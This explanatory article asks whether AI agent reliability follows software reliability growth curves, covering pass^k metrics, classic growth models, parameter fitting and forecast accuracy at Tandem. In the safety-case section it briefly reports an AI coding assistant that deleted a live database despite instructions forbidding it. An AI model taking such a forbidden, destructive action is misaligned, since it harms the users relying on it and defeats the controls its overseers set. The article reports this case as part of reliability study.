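# Does AI agent reliability follow growth curves like those in software defect discovery?

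## What reliability growth means, for software and for AI agents

Reliability growth is the decrease in a system's failure rate as engineers find and remove its defects. Software engineers have modelled it since the early 1970s. They record failures during testing, fit a curve to them, and use it to estimate how many more failures to expect and how much more testing a program needs before release.

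AI agents raise the same practical problem. An AI agent is an AI model, together with its tools and surrounding software, that carries out a task over many steps, such as processing a refund or repairing a program. Agents fail often enough that users want to know the failure rate, and developers keep replacing the agent's model with a newer one that they hope will fail less. Whether the old curves can describe that improvement, let alone forecast it, depends partly on a few terms that engineers use more strictly than people do in everyday speech.

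### Faults, failures and use

In September 2007, users noticed that Excel 2007 displayed the product of 77.1 and 850 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. Joel on Software's *Explaining the Excel Bug* (2007), by a former member of the Excel team, traced the error to the code that turns Excel's internal binary numbers into digits on the screen. Excel had multiplied the numbers correctly, so adding 2 to the result gave 65,537, and a chart drawn from the cell showed the right value.

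The defective display code was a fault, meaning a defect in a system that can cause failures. Each wrong 100,000 on a user's screen was a failure, an occasion when a system does not do what its users require. One fault can cause thousands of failures or none. This one caused no failures for nearly all users, because only 12 of the roughly 18 quintillion numbers that Excel could store triggered it.

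A count of failures therefore means little unless we know how much use produced them. As Musa and Ackerman (1989) put it in *Quantifying Software Validation*, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." Engineers call the amount of use exposure, and measure it in hours of running time, transactions or any other unit that suits the system. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment.

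Failure intensity depends on how people use a program as well as on its faults. A wholesaler who uses Excel to bill a customer every Monday for 850 units at $77.10 each sees a failure every week, while a teacher who uses the same version to average exam marks may never see one. The fault is the same, but the two users have different operational profiles. An operational profile is the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets in real use. Testers' profiles can also differ from those of other users. Joel on Software guessed that most of Microsoft's numeric tests read values through a programming interface that bypassed the display code. If so, those tests would have found the correct number every time.

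### How a defect discovery curve flattens

A defect discovery curve plots the total number of failures found so far against the amount of testing. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, gives a typical record from 72 hours of testing:

| Hours of testing | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New failures | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
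| Total so far | 4 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

The first 24 hours produced 11 failures, the next 24 produced 10, and the last 24 produced 3. Failure intensity fell from about 0.46 failures an hour to about 0.13, so the curve of cumulative failures rises steeply and then flattens. The gaps between failures also lengthened, from half an hour before the first failure to 10.7 hours before the last. But the data are noisy. The fourth eight-hour period had the most failures, and a manager looking at the record on the second day would have seen little sign of improvement.

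The bend comes from repair. A failure leads the testers to a fault, a programmer removes it, and that fault can cause no more failures. Faults that many different inputs trigger tend to show up early and so leave early, which means that later repairs usually buy less than the first ones did. (The standard formulas differ on exactly this point.)

A flattening curve can mislead, though, because the total also stops rising when testing stops, even if nobody has fixed anything. The horizontal axis should therefore show exposure rather than dates. Lyu reports that models worked better once engineers replaced calendar time with the program's running time. Rerunning tests that the program already passes can also flatten the curve without making the program more reliable.

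### Agents and model generations

An agent is less self-contained than a spreadsheet program. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that a test of "an agent" tests a model and a harness working together. The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to outside programs, for example to look up an order. A failure can start in either the model or the harness.

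The model is the part of an agent that developers replace wholesale. A model generation is a newly trained or retrained model released to succeed an earlier one, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded its GPT-5 models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats retraining as the AI counterpart of a repair. That is a strong assumption, because fixing a known line of code and training a new model are very different operations. Even in ordinary software, a new release can introduce faults that its predecessor lacked. When Microsoft (2007) issued its fix for the multiplication error in Excel 2007, it noted that earlier versions were unaffected, so a curve fitted to those versions' failures could not have included that fault.

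Agents also differ from Excel in how they fail. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study for the US defence department, explains that software failures are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result each time. An unrepaired copy of Excel 2007 gets 77.1*850 wrong every time. An agent can handle one refund correctly and fail on an identical one, because the model chooses its words and actions partly at random. Each task therefore has its own probability of success, and a single pass or fail reveals little about that probability.

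Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles for self-driving cars, and in hours of work or tool calls for other agents. Most tests count tasks instead. Lyu objected to counting runs of a program because runs vary widely in length. The same objection applies to tasks, since a two-minute task counts as much as one that takes all day. To account for task length, researchers often use a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability.

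### Why an average success rate is not reliability

Developers usually publish an agent's average success rate over a set of tasks. This measures capability, or what the agent can do at all. But someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs to know how often it will complete a run of jobs without a failure.

Two measures separate these. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other is pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for agents that handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task

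pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k,

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. Nobody knows p exactly, so Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains only successes.

Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a task, called pass^5, is 0.9^5, or 59%. Agent B always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90%, but its pass^5 is higher, at 90%, because it succeeds every time on the tasks it can do.

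| | Agent A: 90% on every task | Agent B: always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) of the extent to which repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. It is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. It equals 1 if attempts at each task always end the same way and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues built it because accuracy alone does not distinguish A from B, and they report that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

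A and B are the two extremes. An agent that averages 90% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 59% to 90%, depending on how its failures are spread across the tasks. An agent that always solves half its tasks and has an 80% chance of solving each of the others also averages 90%, and its pass^5 is 66%.

Real agents with nearly equal average success rates can differ widely in consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.31% and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, averaged 57.37%. Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed 147 on all 20, which puts it close to agent B. Kimi-K3 passed only 68 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed only 31 on all 20, and its results on the other 408 varied from run to run. Their pass^20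 scores were 46.89% and 17.60%. If Astra had had the same 58% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on only about one task in 50,000.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks in the same way, into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never, and uses "reliability" only for the share it solves on every run. Kimi-K3 is more useful than Astra when someone can check the result and try again, because it solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, compared with Astra's 71.01%. Astra is the safer choice for work that nobody checks, especially if its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

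This difference also affects growth curves. Agent B has a list of tasks that it cannot do. If engineers can repair each one as testers find it, fewer remain to be found, and the total number of failures levels off as Lyu's did. Agent A has no such list, so its total will keep rising in a straight line, by about ten failures per hundred attempts, until somebody changes whatever makes it erratic in general. A discovery curve depends on a limited stock of problems that can be used up, and an agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it has one.

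### Three questions in one

People who ask whether agents follow a growth curve often want the answer for a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence, and reasoning based on it, to show that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, breaks it into a precise claim of what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

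With that in view, the question of whether AI agent reliability follows growth curves comes apart into three:

1. Does a curve describe the failures that agents have already had?
2. Does a curve fitted to past generations predict the failures of the next one?
3. Can a fitted curve support a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use?

A curve that fits past failures well may not predict future ones. Musa and Ackerman work through a test in which a program failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time. Their fitted curve put the failure intensity at about 13 per hour at the start of the test and 0.85 at the end. They then used the same curve to predict, with 95% certainty, that the program would reach its release target after no more than 14 new failures, provided that later results followed the same pattern. Lyu similarly says that the fitted curve can predict failures if neither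 the testing nor the use of the software changes radically.

A good fit to past data cannot show that the proviso holds. Two curves may fit the same data about equally well and then diverge, with one levelling off at a final total while the other keeps rising slowly. The National Research Council judged that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because corrections sometimes add new defects, but also because the same program can have different reliability under different operational profiles. Both reasons make the proviso doubtful for a new model generation, because its developers have retrained the model and its users will probably give it harder work than they gave the last one.

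An accurate reliability forecast is also not enough to make a safety case. It may correctly predict that the next agent will fail once in 200 tasks, which is too often for a hospital that can tolerate only one failure in a million. Severity matters too, and in a failure rate, a badly formatted date counts the same as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. Finally, a forecast for the average user may not fit a particular one. The forecast that Excel 2007 would almost never display a wrong product was true, but the wholesaler with the Monday invoice would have been wrong to rely on it.

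Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid once the model, its tools or its data change. A safety case for an agent already in use can draw on tests of that agent, but one that extrapolates a curve from earlier generations to the next would have to justify trust in a model that nobody has yet run.

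## How software reliability growth models work

Extrapolating from past failures requires choosing a formula for the curve. Yim (2025) reports in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* that more than a hundred formulas have been published. Most are variations on a few, which differ mainly in how much a repair reduces failure intensity and whether the number of faults is finite.

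### Jelinski–Moranda: every fault counts the same

One of the earliest models comes from Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*. They supposed that a program enters testing with N faults, where N is fixed but unknown. Every fault adds the same amount, φ, to the failure intensity. When a failure occurs, a programmer removes the fault behind it at once. While the testers wait for failure number i, they have already removed i − 1 faults, so the failure intensity is

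λ_i = φ(N − (i − 1)).

Nothing changes between failures, so the intensity stays constant during each wait, and the average wait is 1/λ_i. For example, if a program has 100 faults and φ is 0.05 a week, testing starts at 5 failures a week, and each repair lowers the intensity by 0.05. After 63 repairs, the intensity is 1.85 a week. When one fault remains, the average wait is 20 weeks. After that fault is repaired, the program never fails again, because the model allows exactly N failures.

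The model's weakest assumption is that every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, point out that even when a repair is certain to have worked, nobody knows whether it removed a large fault or a small one. Under the equal-steps assumption, the Excel 2007 fault, which hardly anyone triggered, would count as much as a fault that crashed the program every time it opened.

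### Failures as a Poisson process

In Jelinski and Moranda's model, the failure intensity stays constant between repairs and drops at each one. Most later models use a smooth curve for the average number of failures and add the randomness separately, with a Poisson process.

A Poisson process describes events that arrive at random around some average rate. Musa and Ackerman give the examples of phone calls reaching a switchboard and taxis breaking down in a city. The number of events in one period reveals nothing about the number in the next, beyond what the average rate already implies. If the expected number of failures by time t is m(t), the probability of seeing exactly n is

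P(n failures by time t) = m(t)^n · e^(−m(t)) / n!

For a program that nobody changes, such as the firmware in a computer terminal, the rate is constant and m(t) is a straight line. In a program under repair the rate falls, and statisticians call the process nonhomogeneous, which only means that the rate varies over time. The curve m(t) then contains the whole model. Its slope at any moment is the failure intensity, λ(t). The chance of getting from time t to time t + s without a failure is

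R = e^(−[m(t + s) − m(t)]).

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so observed counts can differ considerably from the expected number. If a curve gives an expected number of 63, the standard deviation is about 8, and an observed count between 47 and 79 would be unsurprising.

### Goel–Okumoto: the exponential curve

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, combined the Poisson process with a story close to Jelinski and Moranda's. Let a be the expected number of failures that testing would ever reveal, and b the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. During a short period Δt, the expected number of new failures is proportional to the number still to come:

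m(t + Δt) − m(t) ≈ b(a − m(t))Δt.

Dividing by Δt and letting it shrink towards zero gives m′(t) = b(a − m(t)). Since no failures have occurred when testing begins, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), with failure intensity λ(t) = abe^(−bt).

With a = 100 faults and b = 0.05 per week, each remaining fault has roughly a 5% chance of being found each week. By week 20, the expected number of faults found is 100(1 − e^(−1)), or about 63, which leaves about 37 undiscovered.

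The Jelinski–Moranda model has the same average curve, with N in place of a and φ in place of b. N is a definite number of faults, whereas a is an average, so a Goel–Okumoto program with a = 100 might contain 90 faults or 110. Both models imply a finite number of faults, and in both the intensity falls linearly with the number of repairs.

### Musa–Okumoto: repairs that help less and less

Lyu derives the curve from individual faults, which can have different failure rates. If a fault causes failures at rate r, the chance that it is still undiscovered at time t is e^(−rt), so it contributes re^(−rt) to the program's expected intensity. The sum over all faults is the program's expected intensity. When every r is the same, this sum is exactly the Goel–Okumoto curve. When the rates differ, faults with high rates tend to be found first, and those with low rates remain longer. Suppose 50 faults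 each have a rate of 0.09 a week and another 50 have a rate of 0.01. The program starts at 5 failures a week, as it would if all 100 faults had a rate of 0.05. At week 100 it fails 0.18 times a week, more than five times as often as it would with equal rates.

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a simple formula for such programs. They let failure intensity fall exponentially with the number of failures so far:

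λ = λ₀e^(−θm).

Here λ₀ is the intensity at the start of testing, and θ, the decay parameter, sets how much each repair helps. If θ is 0.0136, every repair cuts the intensity by about 1.35% of whatever it was before. Because λ is the slope of m, the formula is also a differential equation, m′(t) = λ₀e^(−θm). Multiplying both sides by e^(θm) and integrating gives

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt), with failure intensity λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt).

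Because a logarithm has no upper limit, the expected number of failures keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The curve can still be used for a program with a finite number of faults, if the faults get so rare that no realistic amount of testing would find them all. Musa and Ackerman recommend it for programs with a very uneven operational profile, in which users run a few functions constantly and others hardly ever.

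### Two curves that agree until week 20

Suppose testing began at 5 failures a week and produced 63 failures in 20 weeks. The Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.05 matches both figures. So does the Musa–Okumoto curve with λ₀ = 5 and θ ≈ 0.0136, a value found by solving ln(1 + 100θ)/θ = 63.2 by trial and error.

| Week | Total failures, Goel–Okumoto | Total failures, Musa–Okumoto | Failures a week, Goel–Okumoto | Failures a week, Musa–Okumoto |
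|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 39 | 38 | 3.03 | 2.98 |
| 20 | 63 | 63 | 1.84 | 2.12 |
| 40 | 86 | 97 | 0.68 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 99 | 151 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

During the first 20 weeks the totals never differ by more than about 1.2 failures, which is far too little to see in data with a standard deviation of several failures. By week 100 the predicted intensities differ by a factor of 19. The Goel–Okumoto program then fails about once every 30 weeks and has a 97% chance of getting through the next week without a failure, while the Musa–Okumoto program fails about twice every three weeks and has a 53% chance. The Musa–Okumoto program would need nearly 42 years of testing to reach the intensity the Goel–Okumoto program reaches in week 100.

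Further testing would help to distinguish between the two models, because Goel–Okumoto predicts 23 more failures between weeks 20 and 40, while Musa–Okumoto predicts 34. But a manager who must decide at week 20 whether to release the program does not have those results.

### Curves with a slow start

Some testing records begin slowly, speed up and then level off, so that the total traces a stretched S. Yamada and colleagues explained this shape in 1983 by the time that it takes to analyse a failure. In their delayed S-shaped model, failures first appear along a Goel–Okumoto curve, f(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)). Engineers then isolate the faults behind them at a rate proportional to the backlog, so m′(t) = b(f(t) − m(t)). The solution is

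m(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)].

With a = 100 and b = 0.05, the failure count is only 26 at week 20. Failure intensity peaks then at 1.84 failures a week, so a program on this curve appears to get worse for 20 weeks before it appears to improve.

Ohba's inflection S-shaped model, from 1984, has a different story. As Yim explains it, the more faults testers find, the more of the remaining ones become detectable. A crash on a login screen, for example, hides every fault on the screens behind it. The detection rate for each remaining fault starts at b/(1 + c) and climbs towards b, which leads to

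m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + ce^(−bt)).

The parameter c measures how much of the program is hidden at the start. If c is 0, the model reduces to the Goel–Okumoto curve. The curve is S-shaped only when c is greater than 1. Both S-shaped models imply a finite number of faults, a.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) lists two more flexible curves that also level off. The Weibull curve raises time in the Goel–Okumoto formula to the power c and becomes S-shaped when c exceeds 1. The Gompertz curve has two shape parameters, k and c, both between 0 and 1. These formulas are based less on assumptions about faults, and engineers choose them mostly because they fit more kinds of data.

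### The power law from hardware

The oldest of these curves began as an observation about machines. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015), Duane studied test programmes for aircraft accessories in 1964 and plotted the total number of failures against total test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fell roughly along straight lines. A straight line on such a plot is a power law,

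m(t) = αt^β, with failure intensity λ(t) = αβt^(β−1).

Crow modeled this pattern as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process in 1974, and the US Army made it a standard tool. The parameter α sets the scale. Reliability improves if the exponent β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 and gets worse if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, testers must quadruple the total test time to halve the failure intensity. A program on that curve with 63 failures by week 20 would have 126 by week 80, and the total would keep rising without limit.

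Duane's curve has no explicit rule for what a repair does. This makes it easy to apply to a system whose faults nobody can list, but it also leaves the formula with no reason for the line to stay straight. The National Research Council raises two further problems. When β is below 1, the formula gives an infinite failure intensity at the start of testing, which is impossible in a real system. The curve also shows reliability improving smoothly during a test, while the design is unchanged, but real improvements come in steps, when engineers install fixes.

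The formulas for all the smooth curves are:

| Model | Expected failures by time t, m(t) | Failure intensity, λ(t) | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | abe^(−bt) | a |
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt) | unlimited |
| Delayed S-shaped | a[1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)] | ab²te^(−bt) | a |
| Inflection S-shaped | a(1 − e^(−bt))/(1 + ce^(−bt)) | ab(1 + c)e^(−bt)/(1 + ce^(−bt))² | a |
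| Duane–Crow | αt^β | αβt^(β−1) | unlimited |
| Weibull | a(1 − e^(−bt^c)) | abct^(c−1)e^(−bt^c) | a |
| Gompertz | a(k^(c^t) − k) | ak^(c^t) · c^t · ln c · ln k | a(1 − k) |

### Estimating the parameters

Engineers usually fit these curves by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. For n failures at times t₁ to t_n in a test of length T, the likelihood of a nonhomogeneous Poisson process is

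L = λ(t₁) · λ(t₂) · … · λ(t_n) · e^(−m(T)).

A curve scores well if its intensity is high at the times when failures occurred, while the last factor lowers the score of a curve that expects too many failures overall. For Goel–Okumoto, setting the derivatives of ln L to zero gives two equations, in which t̄ is the average failure time:

a = n/(1 − e^(−bT))  and  1/b = t̄ + T/(e^(bT) − 1).

A computer solves the equation for b, and a is then calculated from b. In Lyu's 72-hour record, the 24 failures occurred at an average time of 27.4 hours. The fit gives b = 0.0207 per hour and a = 31, which implies seven more failures eventually and an intensity of 0.14 failures per hour at the end of the test. Fitting Musa–Okumoto to the same record gives λ₀ = 0.66 per hour, θ = 0.052 and a final intensity of 0.19. For the next 72 hours of testing, Goel–Okumoto predicts about five more failures and Musa–Okumoto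 about ten. The record is only 1.4 times as probable under the best Goel–Okumoto curve as under the best Musa–Okumoto curve, so the 24 real failures provide almost as little basis for choosing between the models as the invented example did.

Confidence intervals do not cover uncertainty about which curve is correct. For their program with 98 failures, Musa and Ackerman estimated an eventual total of 105 failures, with 95% limits of 101 and 115. Those limits allow for error in the parameters but assume that the exponential curve is correct. If the program follows a logarithmic curve instead, there is no finite total to estimate.

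The number of remaining faults is hard to estimate even when the model is right. If failures are not becoming rarer, the best-fitting N in the Jelinski–Moranda model can be infinite. Littlewood and Sofer found one real program for which the estimate stayed infinite through the first 150 failures. The estimate can also be too low, which is more dangerous. For another program, every estimate of N from the 25th failure onwards equalled the number of faults already removed, implying that none remained, yet the program kept failing.

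Littlewood and Sofer explain why estimates of N are so unstable. The model fits a straight line to failure intensity plotted against failure number, and N is the point where that line reaches zero. The data lie towards the left of the graph, so they fix the line's starting height fairly well, but N is far to the right, where a small error in the slope moves it a long way. Littlewood and Sofer say that this explains large errors, but not why the estimates tend to be too low. Their Bayesian remedy is to average over all plausible starting heights and slopes instead of choosing the single most likely pair. This gave better predictions than the original method in every data set they tried.

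### Five shared assumptions

The models tell different stories about faults, but engineers who use any of them to forecast normally rely on the same five assumptions.

1. The system stays the same apart from repairs. The National Research Council states this as a requirement that design fixes be the only change between one test and the next. If a team adds a feature halfway through, the later failures belong partly to a different program.

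2. Repairs work and add no new faults. Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto take this literally. Musa and Ackerman allow for some imperfect corrections, but their curves still need each correction to reduce failure intensity on average.

3. Testing resembles use. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a report for the US Navy, warns that an estimate does not carry over to an operating environment that is quite different. The National Research Council gives the example of a machine that engineers test and fix in the cold and then test in the heat. It may fail more often than before, even though it has fewer defects. A known difference can sometimes be corrected for. Musa and Ackerman's testers avoided repeating similar cases and so met failures twice as fast as users would, and the forecast for users halved the measured intensity.

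4. Failures are independent. One failure should not make another more or less likely. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, notes that this implies randomised testing, whereas real testers often work through a program in order or search around a fault that they have just found. Lyu defends the assumption with a study of 15 projects that found no significant correlation between failures. He also concedes that one fault can block access to another, but treats this as a minor effect once testers are running the whole system.

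5. Somebody records exposure. It is the t in every formula. Where engineers cannot measure a program's running time, Musa and Ackerman suggest counting commands and multiplying by the average time that each takes. Hong and colleagues do something similar for self-driving cars. They multiply an underlying failure intensity per thousand miles by the distance that each car drove that day, so a parked car contributes nothing.

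Real projects break all five to some degree, and how much damage that does to forecasts is a matter for the models' track record.

### Models that relax the assumptions

The simplest change to Assumption 2 allows some repairs to fail. Goel and Okumoto's imperfect-debugging model replaces the Jelinski–Moranda formula with

λ_i = φ(N − p(i − 1)),

where p is the probability that a repair works. (Tian and Yim both label p the probability of imperfect debugging, but p = 1 gives back the model with perfect repairs, so it must be the probability of success.) With 100 faults and p = 0.9, testers should expect about 111 failures in all, because they will meet some faults more than once.

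Repairs can also create faults. If each repair removes one fault and adds r new ones on average, the number left after m repairs is a − (1 − r)m, and the failure intensity is b times that. This is the imperfect-debugging formula with 1 − r in place of p, so one cannot tell from a failure count alone whether one repair in ten does nothing or one in ten introduces a new fault. In both cases the curve levels off later and at a higher total than with perfect repair. If r reaches 1, reliability does not grow on average.

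Littlewood and Verrall went further and made the effect of each repair uncertain. In their model, the failure rate after each repair is a random draw from a distribution that usually shifts downwards as repairs accumulate. A single repair can make the program worse, and the fitted trend can show reliability declining as well as growing. *Critical Fault-Detecting Time Evaluation in Software with Discrete Compound Poisson Models* (Hsieh, Jeng and Kvam, 2018) relaxes Assumption 4 by using a compound Poisson process, in which several failures can arrive together.

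Assumption 1 is harder to give up, because developers change most programs on purpose. Jelinski and Moranda (1980), in *Metrics of Software Quality*, reported two new models for programs that grow during debugging. Multi-release models keep the familiar curve but restart it with each version. If release k inherits u faults from its predecessor and its new code adds a_k more, the expected failures after the release are

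m_k(t) = (u + a_k)(1 − e^(−b_k·t)),

where b_k is the detection rate for that release. Take the Goel–Okumoto program at week 20, with 37 faults left and an intensity of 1.84 a week. If a new version keeps those faults and adds 40, and b stays at 0.05, the intensity jumps to 3.84 a week before it starts to fall again.

To forecast that jump, an engineer needs a_k before anyone has tested the new version. Musa and Ackerman suggest taking starting values from an earlier release, similar software or the organisation's average. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) describes Bayesian models that combine such prior information, including defect records from previous releases, with test data from the program itself. Earlier data help only to the extent that the new code resembles the old. Frequent releases make forecasting harder still. Yim gives the example of online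 services that developers may update daily or weekly. Each update removes some faults and adds others, so the fixed total of faults that the models assume no longer corresponds to anything in the program.

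## How well the models have predicted failures in real software

Tandem Computers sold machines to businesses that needed them to run without interruption, so before each software release it wanted to know how many defects customers would find. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted nine curves to the test records of four Tandem releases and compared the forecasts with the defects found in the first year of use. Companies rarely publish such comparisons. If the curves fail on ordinary software, there is little reason to expect them to work on AI agents.

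### Four releases at Tandem

Every week, Tandem's testers recorded how long the software had run and how many new defects they had found. Wood counted only major and critical defects, and counted each one once, however many people reported it. To keep the real figures confidential, he rescaled them so that Release 1 had 100 defects in 10,000 hours of testing. The forecasts below come from the Goel–Okumoto curve, which did best of the nine curves.

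| Release | Hours of testing | Defects found in testing | Forecast of defects remaining | Defects found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 10,272 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 5,053 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 11,305 | 42 | 10 | 9 |

Three of the forecasts are within three defects of the outcome, and the fourth is eight times too high. Wood explains that Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so many of its defects had little chance to appear. Release 3 was much the same software with some additions. He therefore treated the two as one release that gained new code partway through testing, and adjusted the discovery times to what they would have been if all the code had been there from the start. The combined forecast was 33 remaining defects, and 28 were found.

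The combined forecast is weaker evidence than the other three. Wood says his team made such changes during testing, not in hindsight, but he also says they looked into Release 2 because its forecast was much too high. Release 4 needed an adjustment too. Other groups were finding many of its defects, so Wood added their testing hours to the total. He concludes that no single method seemed able to handle all the releases.

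The good forecasts also depended on some choices that could easily have gone the other way:

- **When to forecast.** After 58% of the testing hours for Release 1, the curve implied 98 defects in total. The true figure was 134. Wood found that forecasts usually settled down about 60% of the way through the test period, but Release 3 took longer. With 71% of its testing hours complete, the curve still implied 163 defects, twice the 81 that people eventually found.
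- **Which curve to use.** At the end of testing for Release 1, Goel–Okumoto implied 33 remaining defects, the delayed S-shaped curve 2, Gompertz 12 and a curve based on the Pareto distribution 362. Wood had fitted them all to the same 20 weeks of data.
- **How to fit it.** Wood used least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the data. Maximum likelihood would have doubled the forecast for Release 4, from 10 to 20, with 90% limits of 9 and 64.
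- **How to measure exposure.** For Release 4, running time gave a total of 52 defects and calendar time gave 85. The true total was 51. Counting test cases did badly on Release 3, partly because the testers ran many quick automated tests early on.

Wood forecast the number of different defects that would come to light. He did not try to forecast a failure rate, because it was hard to say how an hour of testing compared with an hour of real use. Customers also care about how often software fails, and even a perfect forecast of the defect count leaves that out, because 34 defects could cause 34 failures in a year or thousands.

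### From one release to the next

Wood fitted each release from scratch, so he did not test whether one release's curve could forecast the next. His figures allow a rough test, though. If Release 1 began with 133 defects and testers found 100 of them in 10,000 hours, then the detection rate, b in the Goel–Okumoto formula, was about 0.00014 per hour. Suppose Tandem had kept that rate for the later releases and used only their final testing totals:

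| Release | Forecast with its own curve | Forecast with Release 1's detection rate | Defects found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The borrowed rate works well for Release 4, but for Release 3 it predicts three times too many defects. For Release 2, it does better than the release's own curve but is still far too high. This test is generous because it assumes that the engineers have finished testing the new release. Before testing starts, the simplest forecast is that the next release will have as many defects as the last one. That would have been nearly right for Release 2 (134 forecast, 128 found by the end of the first year), but almost 60% too high for both Release 3 (128 forecast, 81 found) and Release 4 (81 forecast, 51 found).

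*Empirical evaluation of defect projection models for widely-deployed production software systems* (2004) tested this kind of forecast on defects reported by users of 22 releases of four systems, including the operating system OpenBSD and the web server Tomcat. The Weibull curve fitted best in 16 of the 22 releases, but the researchers could not reliably predict the parameters for a new release. They tried to forecast them from earlier releases, using moving averages and exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent values. In half of their forecasting experiments, the results were worse than if they had simply reused the latest release's parameters.

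### How to score a forecast

In February 2025, Derek Jones complained on a system safety mailing list that researchers kept fitting curves to old failures without checking them against the next failure. Littlewood replied in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025) that he had published ways to make this check about forty years earlier. The main account is *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986), which was meant to help users choose a model for their own data rather than look for one that was best in general. *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* (Abdel-Ghaly, 1986) applied the methods to ten models and 18 records of the times between failures.

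The test bases each forecast only on data an engineer would have had at the time. Abdel-Ghaly fits a model to, say, the first 35 failures and forecasts the wait for the 36th. He then adds the actual wait to the data, fits the model again, forecasts the 37th, and so on.

Each forecast is a whole probability distribution, but there is only one outcome to compare it with. If a model gives a 20% chance of a failure within 100 seconds and the failure comes after exactly 100 seconds, nobody can say from that one case whether 20% was right. The solution is to look at many forecasts together. For each one, Abdel-Ghaly calculates

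u = the probability, according to the model, of a failure by the time when it actually occurred.

In this example, u is 0.2. If the forecasts are right, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them are below 0.1 and half are below 0.5. A u-plot shows the actual share of values below each level, and it stays close to the diagonal when the forecasts are good. If the plot is above the diagonal, there are too many small values of u, so failures are arriving sooner than the model predicted and the model is too optimistic. The largest vertical gap between the plot and the diagonal measures how far off the forecasts are.

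Abdel-Ghaly tried this on 136 recorded failures from a system Musa had studied, starting with the 36th failure. The Jelinski–Moranda model was too optimistic, with a gap of 0.19. The Littlewood–Verrall model, which treats the effect of each repair as uncertain, was too pessimistic, with a gap of 0.14. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large.

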